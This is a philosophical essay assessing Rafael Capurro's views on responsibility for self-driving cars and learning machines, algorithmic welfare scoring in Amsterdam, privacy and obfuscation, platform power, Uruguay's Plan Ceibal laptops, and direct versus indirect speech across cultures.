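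Capurro's account of the technology is partly out of date. He wrote in 2019 that nobody could guarantee that algorithms would cope with pedestrians, cyclists and dogs in unforeseeable situations. Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020 and has since expanded to other American cities. Nobody can yet guarantee that the algorithms will cope in every such situation, but nobody can guarantee that human drivers will either.

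Lawmakers have mostly reached Capurro's conclusion about who is responsible for self-driving cars, without settling what autonomy is. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act of 2024 makes a company or other body responsible for how an authorized vehicle drives itself, and protects the person in the driving seat from prosecution for it. A California law that took effect in July 2026 lets police send the manufacturer a notice of a traffic violation when there is no driver to ticket. These rules differ from Capurro's view mainly in putting less responsibility on the buyer. This seems right, since the owner of such a car has no more control over how it drives than a passenger has.

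### Moral agents without minds

Floridi and Sanders argued in *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004) that a thing can be a moral agent without having a mind. An agent in their sense responds to its surroundings, can change its state without being prompted, and can change the rules by which it does so. It is a moral agent if its actions can cause good or evil. Whether something meets these conditions depends on the level of abstraction used to describe it. A program that adjusts hospital doses may look autonomous to a nurse who sees only the doses, but mechanical to the engineer who reads the code.

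Capurro counters this with a passage from a 2008 reply by Deborah Johnson and Keith Miller. They grant that computers appear autonomous at some levels of abstraction, but deny that this makes them autonomous "in some broad and general sense". They argue that choosing a description under which computers look like moral agents doesn't settle whether they are. Capurro agrees, and thinks the confusion between who and what "comes to a head" when people attribute moral responsibility to algorithms.

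This last objection only partly applies to Floridi and Sanders, who do not say that programs are responsible. They distinguish responsibility, which needs intentions and the like, from accountability. An accountable agent is the source of some good or evil, and people may correct, disconnect or delete it, but blaming it is pointless. Capurro would accept nearly all of this about the hospital program, but he would object to calling the program a moral agent. In the chapter on humanoid robots, he instead distinguishes a "what-agent" from a "who-agent" that can criticize its own rules.

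Floridi and Sanders's vocabulary lets them say that a program did something bad even when no human being did anything wrong, which is useful for an engineer who has to fix the program. But a company that has sold a dangerous product could also use this vocabulary to blame the product as the moral agent, so Capurro's is safer in this respect. The two sides are closer on whether machines have minds. Floridi's *AI as Agency Without Intelligence* (2023) describes ChatGPT and other language models as having agency without intelligence.

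### Who answers for a machine that learns

A more serious objection is that there may be nobody we can fairly hold responsible for what a learning system does. Andreas Matthias called this the "responsibility gap" in 2004. We normally hold people responsible for what they control and could have foreseen. A system that keeps learning once it is in use may do things that neither its makers nor its users could predict. It would then be unfair to blame them, and there would be no point in blaming the machine instead.

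In 2012, Capurro wrote that the decisions of such programs "remain lastly dependent on the programmers themselves". This does not meet the objection, because the programmers of a learning system choose its goal and its training data but not each thing it learns, and often they cannot explain afterwards what it has learned.

Capurro gives a better answer in his chapter on humanoid robots. He says that a person may depend on a robot only if there is "a who behind the what", somebody who takes responsibility for the consequences. The robot should make decisions only within a set context and with the informed consent of the people it deals with. If its algorithms can adapt, those responsible should watch for new behaviour and limit it, especially when the users are physically or mentally weak. He thinks the law could require such monitoring in health care.

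This changes why people are responsible for a decision. They are responsible because they chose to put an unpredictable system among other people and undertook to watch it, rather than because they made or foresaw the decision. We treat the keeper of a tiger in much the same way. He is responsible if it bites a visitor, even though he couldn't predict which one, because he knew the animal was dangerous.

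Capurro's answer leaves two problems. Informed consent makes sense for a patient whom a robot lifts out of bed, but a pedestrian has not consented to a passing driverless taxi. Capurro also does not separate blame from compensation. A 2018 British law makes a self-driving car's insurer compensate the victim first and lets it recover the money from whoever was at fault. That solves the problem of compensation, but if everyone was careful and the car still killed someone, there may be nobody to blame, and Capurro's principle does not change that.

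### Reasons and principles in 2026

In "Enculturating Algorithms", Capurro makes his boldest claim about what machines can do. While discussing Hamlet's hesitation, he remarks that algorithms know nothing about hesitating, which he thinks people need to do before they decide. He continues, "In fact, they know nothing at all and they do not learn."

Capurro says that algorithms do not learn, but he is writing about the systems that people use, and those do learn. His claim is true if an algorithm is only a finite list of steps, like a recipe, but then it is rather uninteresting. A year later, he conceded that artificial intelligences might be able to learn, "anthropomorphically speaking", from their failures, which he says are really ours.

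Language models do more than avoid past failures. Engineers train them mainly to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, but what the models pick up carries over to other tasks. A model shown a few letters of complaint sorted by urgency can sort the rest, even if nobody trained it to sort complaints, and it is hard to see why this wouldn't count as learning.

Language models can also interpret norms, which Capurro said the car could not do. A model told about the tree and the white line can explain what the line is for and why one may cross it. Developers can also give a model a general principle and leave it to apply that principle to cases nobody foresaw. Models sometimes apply such principles badly, and a model that states a good reason does not necessarily act on it.

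Capurro could reply that the makers gave the model its principles, just as they gave the car its rules. But people also get their first principles from others, mostly their parents, and we don't call them heteronomous for life. Autonomy depends on what they can do with those principles afterwards. Capurro's claims that machines do not learn, cannot interpret a norm and cannot give reasons of their own are about ability, and the evidence now counts against them as general claims about AI.

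Capurro's claims about responsibility do not depend on his claims about intelligence and autonomy. Suppose a driverless taxi runs a red light, injures a cyclist, and then explains very well why it did so. The cyclist still needs somebody to pay for her treatment and somebody who can be sorry. The taxi has no money and, as far as anyone knows, nothing to lose. Capurro writes that human beings are moved by "the care for a good life", and that caring for oneself always means caring for others. A machine could reason very well about traffic without caring in this way, so more evidence of its skill would not show that it cares.

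Capurro's joke about philosophers is awkward now that language models can continue his conversation with Dunker and Bretting, and some of their answers would be more direct. Taken literally, the proviso would now require him to reconsider who is responsible. He would do better to drop it and say that an agent must have a life of its own at stake before it can be responsible for anything.

Capurro cannot rule out in advance that a machine might one day have such a life. In 2012, he pointed out that Kant ascribed dignity to every rational nature, not only to humans, and that on Kant's principles nobody could manufacture a being that is an end in itself. But that last argument depends on the noumenal world, which Capurro has given up. Capurro himself says only that the moral autonomy of artificial agents is "purely speculative, at least at this stage", and that it is cynical to spend public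 money on creating beings to whom we would have obligations while we neglect our existing obligations to billions of people.

It is unclear whether Capurro thinks language models have changed the situation. The latest date on the web version of his 2020 paper is that of a talk in Athens on 17 October 2022, about six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT. As of May 2026, the index of his collected texts had no title on language models, though he may have discussed them elsewhere.

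## Algorithms, privacy and power in a networked society

If people alone are responsible for what machines decide, they need to know what they are responsible for. In "Enculturating Algorithms", Capurro wants them to ask in what context an algorithm is made and used, for what purpose, by whom and for whom, and to set its rules accordingly. The title is slightly misleading, because he thinks every algorithm already belongs to a culture, and enculturating it means making this explicit.

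### Four questions about an algorithm

Capurro starts from the computer scientist Donald Knuth's definition of an algorithm in *The Art of Computer Programming* (1968). An algorithm is a finite set of rules that gives a sequence of operations for solving a type of problem, and it has five features. It stops after a finite number of steps (finiteness), and each step is unambiguous (definiteness). It starts from given data (input) and produces a result (output). Every step is simple enough for a person to carry out with pencil and paper (effectiveness). Knuth remarked that cookbook recipes tend to lack definiteness because they use inexact quantities, such as a dash of salt.

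These features leave out the people who write an algorithm or live with its results. Capurro includes them by calling algorithms "reified social practices". A welfare office, for example, was deciding which applications to check long before it had computers. Its caseworkers followed rules, some unwritten, about what looked suspicious and how much trouble an honest applicant should have to put up with. Programmers who turn this practice into software also build in its norms, which are then harder to notice. Capurro concludes that such decision-making "is not neutral just because it is logical and executed by a machine".

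This claim is too broad if it covers all algorithms. Euclid's method for finding the greatest common divisor of two numbers has all five features, and it gives the same answer in Athens and Beijing. Norms become involved when somebody decides what to count and how the result will affect people. The claim is right about algorithms that involve such decisions, which are Capurro's main interest.

Amsterdam's Smart Check is a good case for applying Capurro's questions because the city worked hard to make it fair. Eileen Guo, Gabriel Geiger and Justin-Casimir Braun described the system in a June 2025 investigation for *MIT Technology Review*, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. Smart Check gave each welfare application a risk score based on fifteen characteristics, such as the applicant's assets and earlier benefits, and flagged some for investigation. The designers excluded nationality,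 gender and age.

The context was a recent Dutch scandal over this kind of system. The tax authority had wrongly accused tens of thousands of parents of cheating on childcare benefits, and the government resigned over it in January 2021. The officials' purpose was to catch errors and fraud while sparing honest applicants needless investigations. City staff and consultants built the system from records of past investigations. The question "for whom" concerns both the city, which would use the scores, and the applicants, who would have to live with the results. A council of benefit recipients and their advocates objected, but the city went ahead with a pilot.

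Capurro's questions reveal this conflict of interest, which is not visible in the list of fifteen characteristics, but they would not have revealed what went wrong. An early version of the algorithm wrongly flagged migrants more often than other people, so the developers adjusted the training data until the difference had almost disappeared in tests. When the city tried the new version on real applications in 2023, it wrongly flagged Dutch nationals and women more often instead. It also did no better than the caseworkers, and the city dropped it. Somebody had to count the errors to discover this, and Capurro does not include whether an algorithm works among his questions.

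Capurro also gives no rule for how many honest applicants a city may investigate to catch one cheat, or what it should do when the people affected say no. He would presumably reply that citizens have to debate this among themselves. He does say that in a democracy the cultural framework around an algorithm is always open to question.

### Regulating a river

Capurro is more definite about the spirit in which people should make the rules. He contrasts ruling a society, which he associates with Confucius, with regulating it the way one regulates a river's current. He takes the image from Taoism, the Chinese tradition that goes back to Laozi, and its idea of *wu wei*. This literally means "non-action", but Taoists use it for acting without forcing things. In a keynote address in Beijing, Capurro (2010) translated it as "circulate – instead of blocking!"

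In the address, he says that censors can block information from getting out and that overload can stop people from taking it in. He feared that a Confucian information society would suffocate and a libertarian one would fall into chaos, and he offered Taoism as a way to avoid both. When a Japanese audience asked him why he had chosen Taoism over Confucianism, Capurro (2023) repeated this passage in *Global Information Ethics*. He added that it would be small-minded to set his approach against that of Charles Ess, an American philosopher who draws on Confucius.

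The river is a useful image for some problems. In 2019, WhatsApp stopped users worldwide from forwarding a message to more than five chats at once, to slow the spread of rumours. This regulated the flow without forbidding any message. But engineers who regulate a river also decide whose fields will flood, and the rule "don't block" does not help them choose. Some information should be blocked, such as a patient's file being sent to her employer. Capurro would agree, because he also defends privacy.

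### Revealing and concealing who one is

For Capurro, privacy is the freedom to reveal or conceal who one is. In *Never Enter Your Real Data*, Capurro (2011) argues that "public" and "private" describe the role data play in a particular social setting, not properties of the data themselves, so nobody can tell from a name or date of birth alone whether it is private. He sees nothing wrong with using a pseudonym on a network meant for fun and friendship, but he thinks scientists have to sign their work, except perhaps under political persecution.

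Secrecy differs from privacy, although Capurro does not explain how. A fact is secret when somebody keeps others from knowing it. If all of a woman's friends know she is pregnant, her pregnancy is not a secret, but she may still want to choose when her employer finds out. A ministry can keep secrets, but it has no privacy under Capurro's definition because it is not a "who".

His emphasis on social settings comes from the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who developed the idea of "contextual integrity" in *Privacy in Context* (2010). Each context, such as medicine or friendship, has its own roles, purposes and norms. Information keeps its contextual integrity if it is passed on according to the norms of the context in which people shared it. Those norms depend on the sender, the recipient, the person the information is about, the type of information and the terms on which it is shared. A doctor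 may send test results to a specialist but not to the patient's employer.

Nissenbaum offers a test for flows of information, while Capurro describes people's freedom to reveal and conceal. In a village where everyone by custom tells the priest who visits whom, the reports follow the local norms, but nobody is free to conceal who came to dinner. Nissenbaum handles such cases by judging the norms themselves against wider moral and political principles. Capurro accepts this, and the freedom he describes is an obvious candidate for one of those principles.

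Capurro thinks a new imperative threatens this freedom: "Communicate all the time everything to everybody!" No company has stated it this directly, but he thinks people follow it when they feel obliged to be online and reachable all day. The wording echoes Kant's rule that people should act only on principles everyone could follow. The new imperative fails that test because nobody would have time to read everything if everybody sent everything to everybody.

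Capurro told agora42 that a world without secrets would be hell, and that anyone who asks whether you have something to hide should be told it is none of their business. One of his reasons is that we do not fully know ourselves, so he sees no point in exposing ourselves to others who don't fully know themselves either. This is a weak reason. Patients know little about how their bodies work, but they should still tell a doctor where it hurts. He gives a better reason in the 2017 interview, where he says that a duty to conceal everything would be just as inhuman as a duty to reveal everything. This reason is better because either duty would take away people's choice about what to reveal.

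### False data and fair rules

Capurro got his advice about false data from a young woman he met at a conference in January 2011, who told him that she never entered her real data online. He replied that this sounded like a maxim from Nietzsche, to learn to lie to survive in a digital environment. She asked what would happen if everybody did it. Capurro writes that the consequences "would be very bad", and "not only for Mr Zuckerberg".

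He still defends the advice, though with some irony. He argues that if a network's rules do not require a real name, a person who enters a nickname is only playing a game, not lying. His example, Facebook, is a poor one because its terms at the time required real names. German regulators and courts argued over this rule for years. In 2022, the Federal Court of Justice ruled that Facebook had to let two users who had joined before 2018 appear under pseudonyms.

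Capurro later found support in *Obfuscation* (2015), a handbook by Finn Brunton and Nissenbaum on hiding real data among misleading data. One of their examples is TrackMeNot, a browser extension that sends random search queries to make the user's own harder to pick out. Capurro calls such methods guerrilla tactics.

These tactics do little against a large platform, because giving a false birthday does not hide where a user's phone is at night. Capurro gives the example of Moli, a social network whose members could keep separate profiles for work and for friends. The media scholar Michael Zimmer tried it and noticed that the company could still see all his profiles, linked by one email address, postcode and birth date. Capurro therefore admits that the guerrillas need a "legal supplement". In the interview, he adds that whistle-blowers are needed more than ever, as are national and international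 rules of fair play.

Capurro is not very specific about the rules. In 2011, he wanted the law to protect people when their data move from one context to another, and he wanted informed consent, as in medicine, for all kinds of personal data. He also took up the idea of *habeas data*, modelled on *habeas corpus*, the protection against unlawful imprisonment. But he does not say who would enforce an international rule, what the penalty would be, or whether clicking "agree" on long terms of service counts as consent.

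European lawmakers have since supplied many of these details. Under the General Data Protection Regulation, which took effect in 2018, a company must collect personal data for a stated purpose and can be fined up to four per cent of its worldwide turnover. The Digital Markets Act forbids the largest platforms from combining personal data from their different services without consent, which is close to what Capurro asked for. In April 2025, the European Commission fined Meta, Facebook's parent company, €200 million under this act. Capurro told agora42 in 2017 that states were fairly powerless against the digital giants. This now looks too pessimistic, although the fine was less than Meta's average daily revenue.

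International rules are weaker. No international body can fine a company under the Council of Europe's Convention 108, a 1981 data protection treaty. The treaty is open to countries outside Europe, and in 2013 Capurro's native Uruguay became the first of them to join.

### Customers and data owners

Capurro once had much higher hopes for the internet. In the age of newspapers and television, a few institutions sent messages and everybody else received them. In *Homo Digitalis*, Capurro describes how passive receivers became active senders with worldwide reach. He calls the result a message society. Twenty years later, he told agora42, it was as if heaven had turned into hell. Large companies had occupied the digital channels and now decided what people could say there. He pointed out that we could not privatize all our streets and squares, but had done exactly this online.

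Capurro concludes in the interview that class struggles in this century are also "between digital customers and data owners". Billions of people give a few companies their data for nothing and are happy with the "free" services they get in return. In agora42 he sharpens this into satire, describing the successor to Marx's proletariat as a worldwide "cybertariat" that wears jeans and hoodies and works cheerfully for capital, enslaved of its own free will. He also compares data to the fetish in Marx's theory, because people treat data as if it circulated by itself and nobody profited from it.

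Search engines began as tools for finding scientific literature, which was Capurro's first profession. In *Information Cultures in the Digital Age*, he recalls that in Karlsruhe in the 1980s it was hard to imagine such tools becoming a key technology of the next century.

The conflict of interest Capurro describes is real. A company that sells targeted advertising earns more when it knows more about its users, and the users bear the risk of a leak. But it is doubtful that the users form a class in Marx's sense. Marx's workers had to sell their labour to eat, while most people on a social network earn their living elsewhere and may even own shares in the company through a pension fund. Users can also delete their accounts, so the word "slaves" is wrong.

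The Austrian sociologist Christian Fuchs makes the stricter argument that social media users are doing unpaid labour, because they produce the data that the platforms turn into money. Capurro welcomes this analysis and says that universities and politics need a Marxian perspective more than ever, though he treats class struggle as only one form of a wider play of power. Fuchs also objects that the freedom to communicate, which Capurro defends as a human right, remains unrealized while economic power is so unequal. Capurro agrees that this is the challenge but does not say how to meet it.

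### Plan Ceibal

Schools might at least help children understand what they are giving away. When Dunker and Bretting asked what schools should teach, Capurro began with a warning from Uruguay. In 2007, the government launched Plan Ceibal, which promised a laptop to every child at a state school and had reached 362,000 pupils by October 2009. Capurro thinks the plan was a good idea, but he says state education was in serious trouble ten years later, and he cites a university rector in Montevideo who compared it with Tanzania's. He attributes this to social and economic causes, such as whether children have books at home and parents who went to university.

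The comparison with Tanzania is hard to take seriously. In the 2022 round of PISA, the international test of fifteen-year-olds, Uruguay scored 409 in mathematics, while the average for the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, was 472. That gap shows a serious problem, but in Latin America only Chile did better than Uruguay.

A country's results also cannot show what effect the laptops had, because nobody knows how its pupils would have done without them. The government had delivered the laptops region by region, so in *The Impact of a One Laptop per Child Program on Learning*, Gioia de Melo, Alina Machado and Alfonso Miranda (2014) could follow the same children over time and compare the progress of those who had owned laptops for different lengths of time. They found no effect on mathematics or reading after two years. María Lucía Yanguas (2020) compared older and younger cohorts and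 found that the programme had not led people to stay in education longer either.

In the best experiment, Julian Cristia and colleagues (2017) studied 318 rural primary schools in Peru, where chance had determined which schools got laptops first. After fifteen months, the schools that got them first had 1.18 computers per pupil, up from 0.12, but their pupils did no better in mathematics or language.

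How teachers use the laptops seems to matter more. Marcelo Perera and Diego Aboal (2019) studied an online mathematics platform that Plan Ceibal added later, which adapts its exercises to each pupil. They found that it raised scores by about 0.2 standard deviations, enough to move an average pupil from the 50th percentile to about the 58th, and that poorer children gained more. Their study was not a randomized trial, so this figure is less certain than the Peruvian result. Capurro is therefore right that a laptop does not make up for a poor start in life. But the studies don't support blaming the programme for the state of Uruguayan schools, and the mathematics platform seems to have slightly narrowed the gap between poorer and richer pupils.

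### Translation and indirect speech

Capurro himself proposes that schools teach translation. People who learn a foreign language gain some distance from their own culture and its prejudices. He means translation in a broad sense, and also wants pupils to practise translating between life online and life offline. In *Intercultural Information Ethics*, Capurro (2008) takes from the writer Susan Sontag the idea that translators have an ethical task to let the foreign language change their own.

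Capurro's example is privacy, which Europeans and Americans usually defend as an individual right. This puzzles Buddhists, who deny that there is a permanent self to hold such a right. The Thai philosopher Soraj Hongladarom instead based privacy on Buddhist compassion. Capurro, who does not believe in a permanent self either, called this an amazing insight for a Westerner.

Capurro's longest exercise in translation is the chapter of *Homo Digitalis* on direct and indirect speech, which discusses the same subject as the Beijing address. He claims that moral traditions favour direct speech in the "Far West" and indirect speech in the "Far East". His Western model is *parrhesia*, the frank speech of the ancient Greeks, which Foucault had studied. Someone who practises it tells the truth to a more powerful person or group, such as a tyrant or a hostile majority, and risks exile or death. For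 China, he follows the French sinologist François Jullien. Chinese scholars also criticized their rulers, but through hints and poems that a ruler could tolerate. Confucius taught by hints as well, and left his pupils to work out the rest.

The contrast matters for privacy because a hint lets the speaker reveal something and conceal it at the same time, which somebody who had sworn to communicate everything could not do. Capurro gives an example from *The Tale of Genji*, an early eleventh-century Japanese novel. Prince Genji writes to a princess in mourning and adds a poem on purple paper with a spray of wisteria. She replies with only a short poem, and he keeps gazing at it, unsure what it means.

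Such contrasts can be criticized for treating whole cultures as uniform. In *Response by Wolfgang Welsch*, the German philosopher Welsch (2026) describes arguing in the 1990s with intercultural thinkers who, he says, always ended up treating cultures as uniform and sharply separate. He reminds them that cultures, unlike states, have no clear borders. He does not mention Capurro, but some of Capurro's sentences are open to the charge, such as the claim that indirect speech "pervades" Chinese politics, economy and literature. The Swiss sinologist Jean François Billeter attacked Jullien on similar grounds in *Contre François Jullien* (2006). China also has its own heroes of frank speech. In the 1560s, the official Hai Rui told the Jiajing Emperor in writing that he was vain and neglected his duties, and according to tradition Hai Rui bought his own coffin first.

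Capurro's reply, given in Beijing, is that the distinction is not an opposition and is "nothing but a starting point", which needs empirical research. He also describes indirect speech in the West, from French diplomacy to philosophers who hid their real views between the lines. In the 2008 chapter, he repeats the philosopher Karl Baier's warning about East–West stereotypes, and also warns that people who deny that cultures differ may end up promoting a "world culture" that mostly reflects the interests and lifestyle of a small part of humanity.

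Both warnings are sensible, but Capurro does not always follow the one about stereotypes. In "Enculturating Algorithms", he connects digital surveillance in China with the search for a Confucian harmony, although Snowden had shown that the United States could run an enormous surveillance programme without a Confucian tradition. His practical advice does not depend on this cultural contrast, so readers can judge whether "don't block" is a good maxim without deciding whether he is right about Chinese culture.

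### Self-mastery and release

At the end of the interview, Capurro says that we should get rid of the ambitions and obsessions that come with digitization, without demonizing it. He recommends the Socratic virtues of *enkrateia* (self-mastery) and *autarkeia*, which he translates as self-restraint, although it usually means self-sufficiency. He thinks the West should also learn from Buddhist practices of release, selflessness and communion with other beings. In Beijing, he similarly recommended Taoism as an "anti-stress life technology" that teaches people not to depend on any single medium.

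These remedies are hard for an individual to follow. A fifteen-year-old with a phone has to control herself when engineers are paid to keep her looking at it and all her friends are on the same app. Australia decided that this was too much to expect, and since December 2025 it has required the large social networks to keep children under sixteen from having accounts. Capurro would probably not object, since he wants laws as well as virtues. But such a law will no longer protect her once she turns sixteen, and she will then need some of the self-mastery he recommends.
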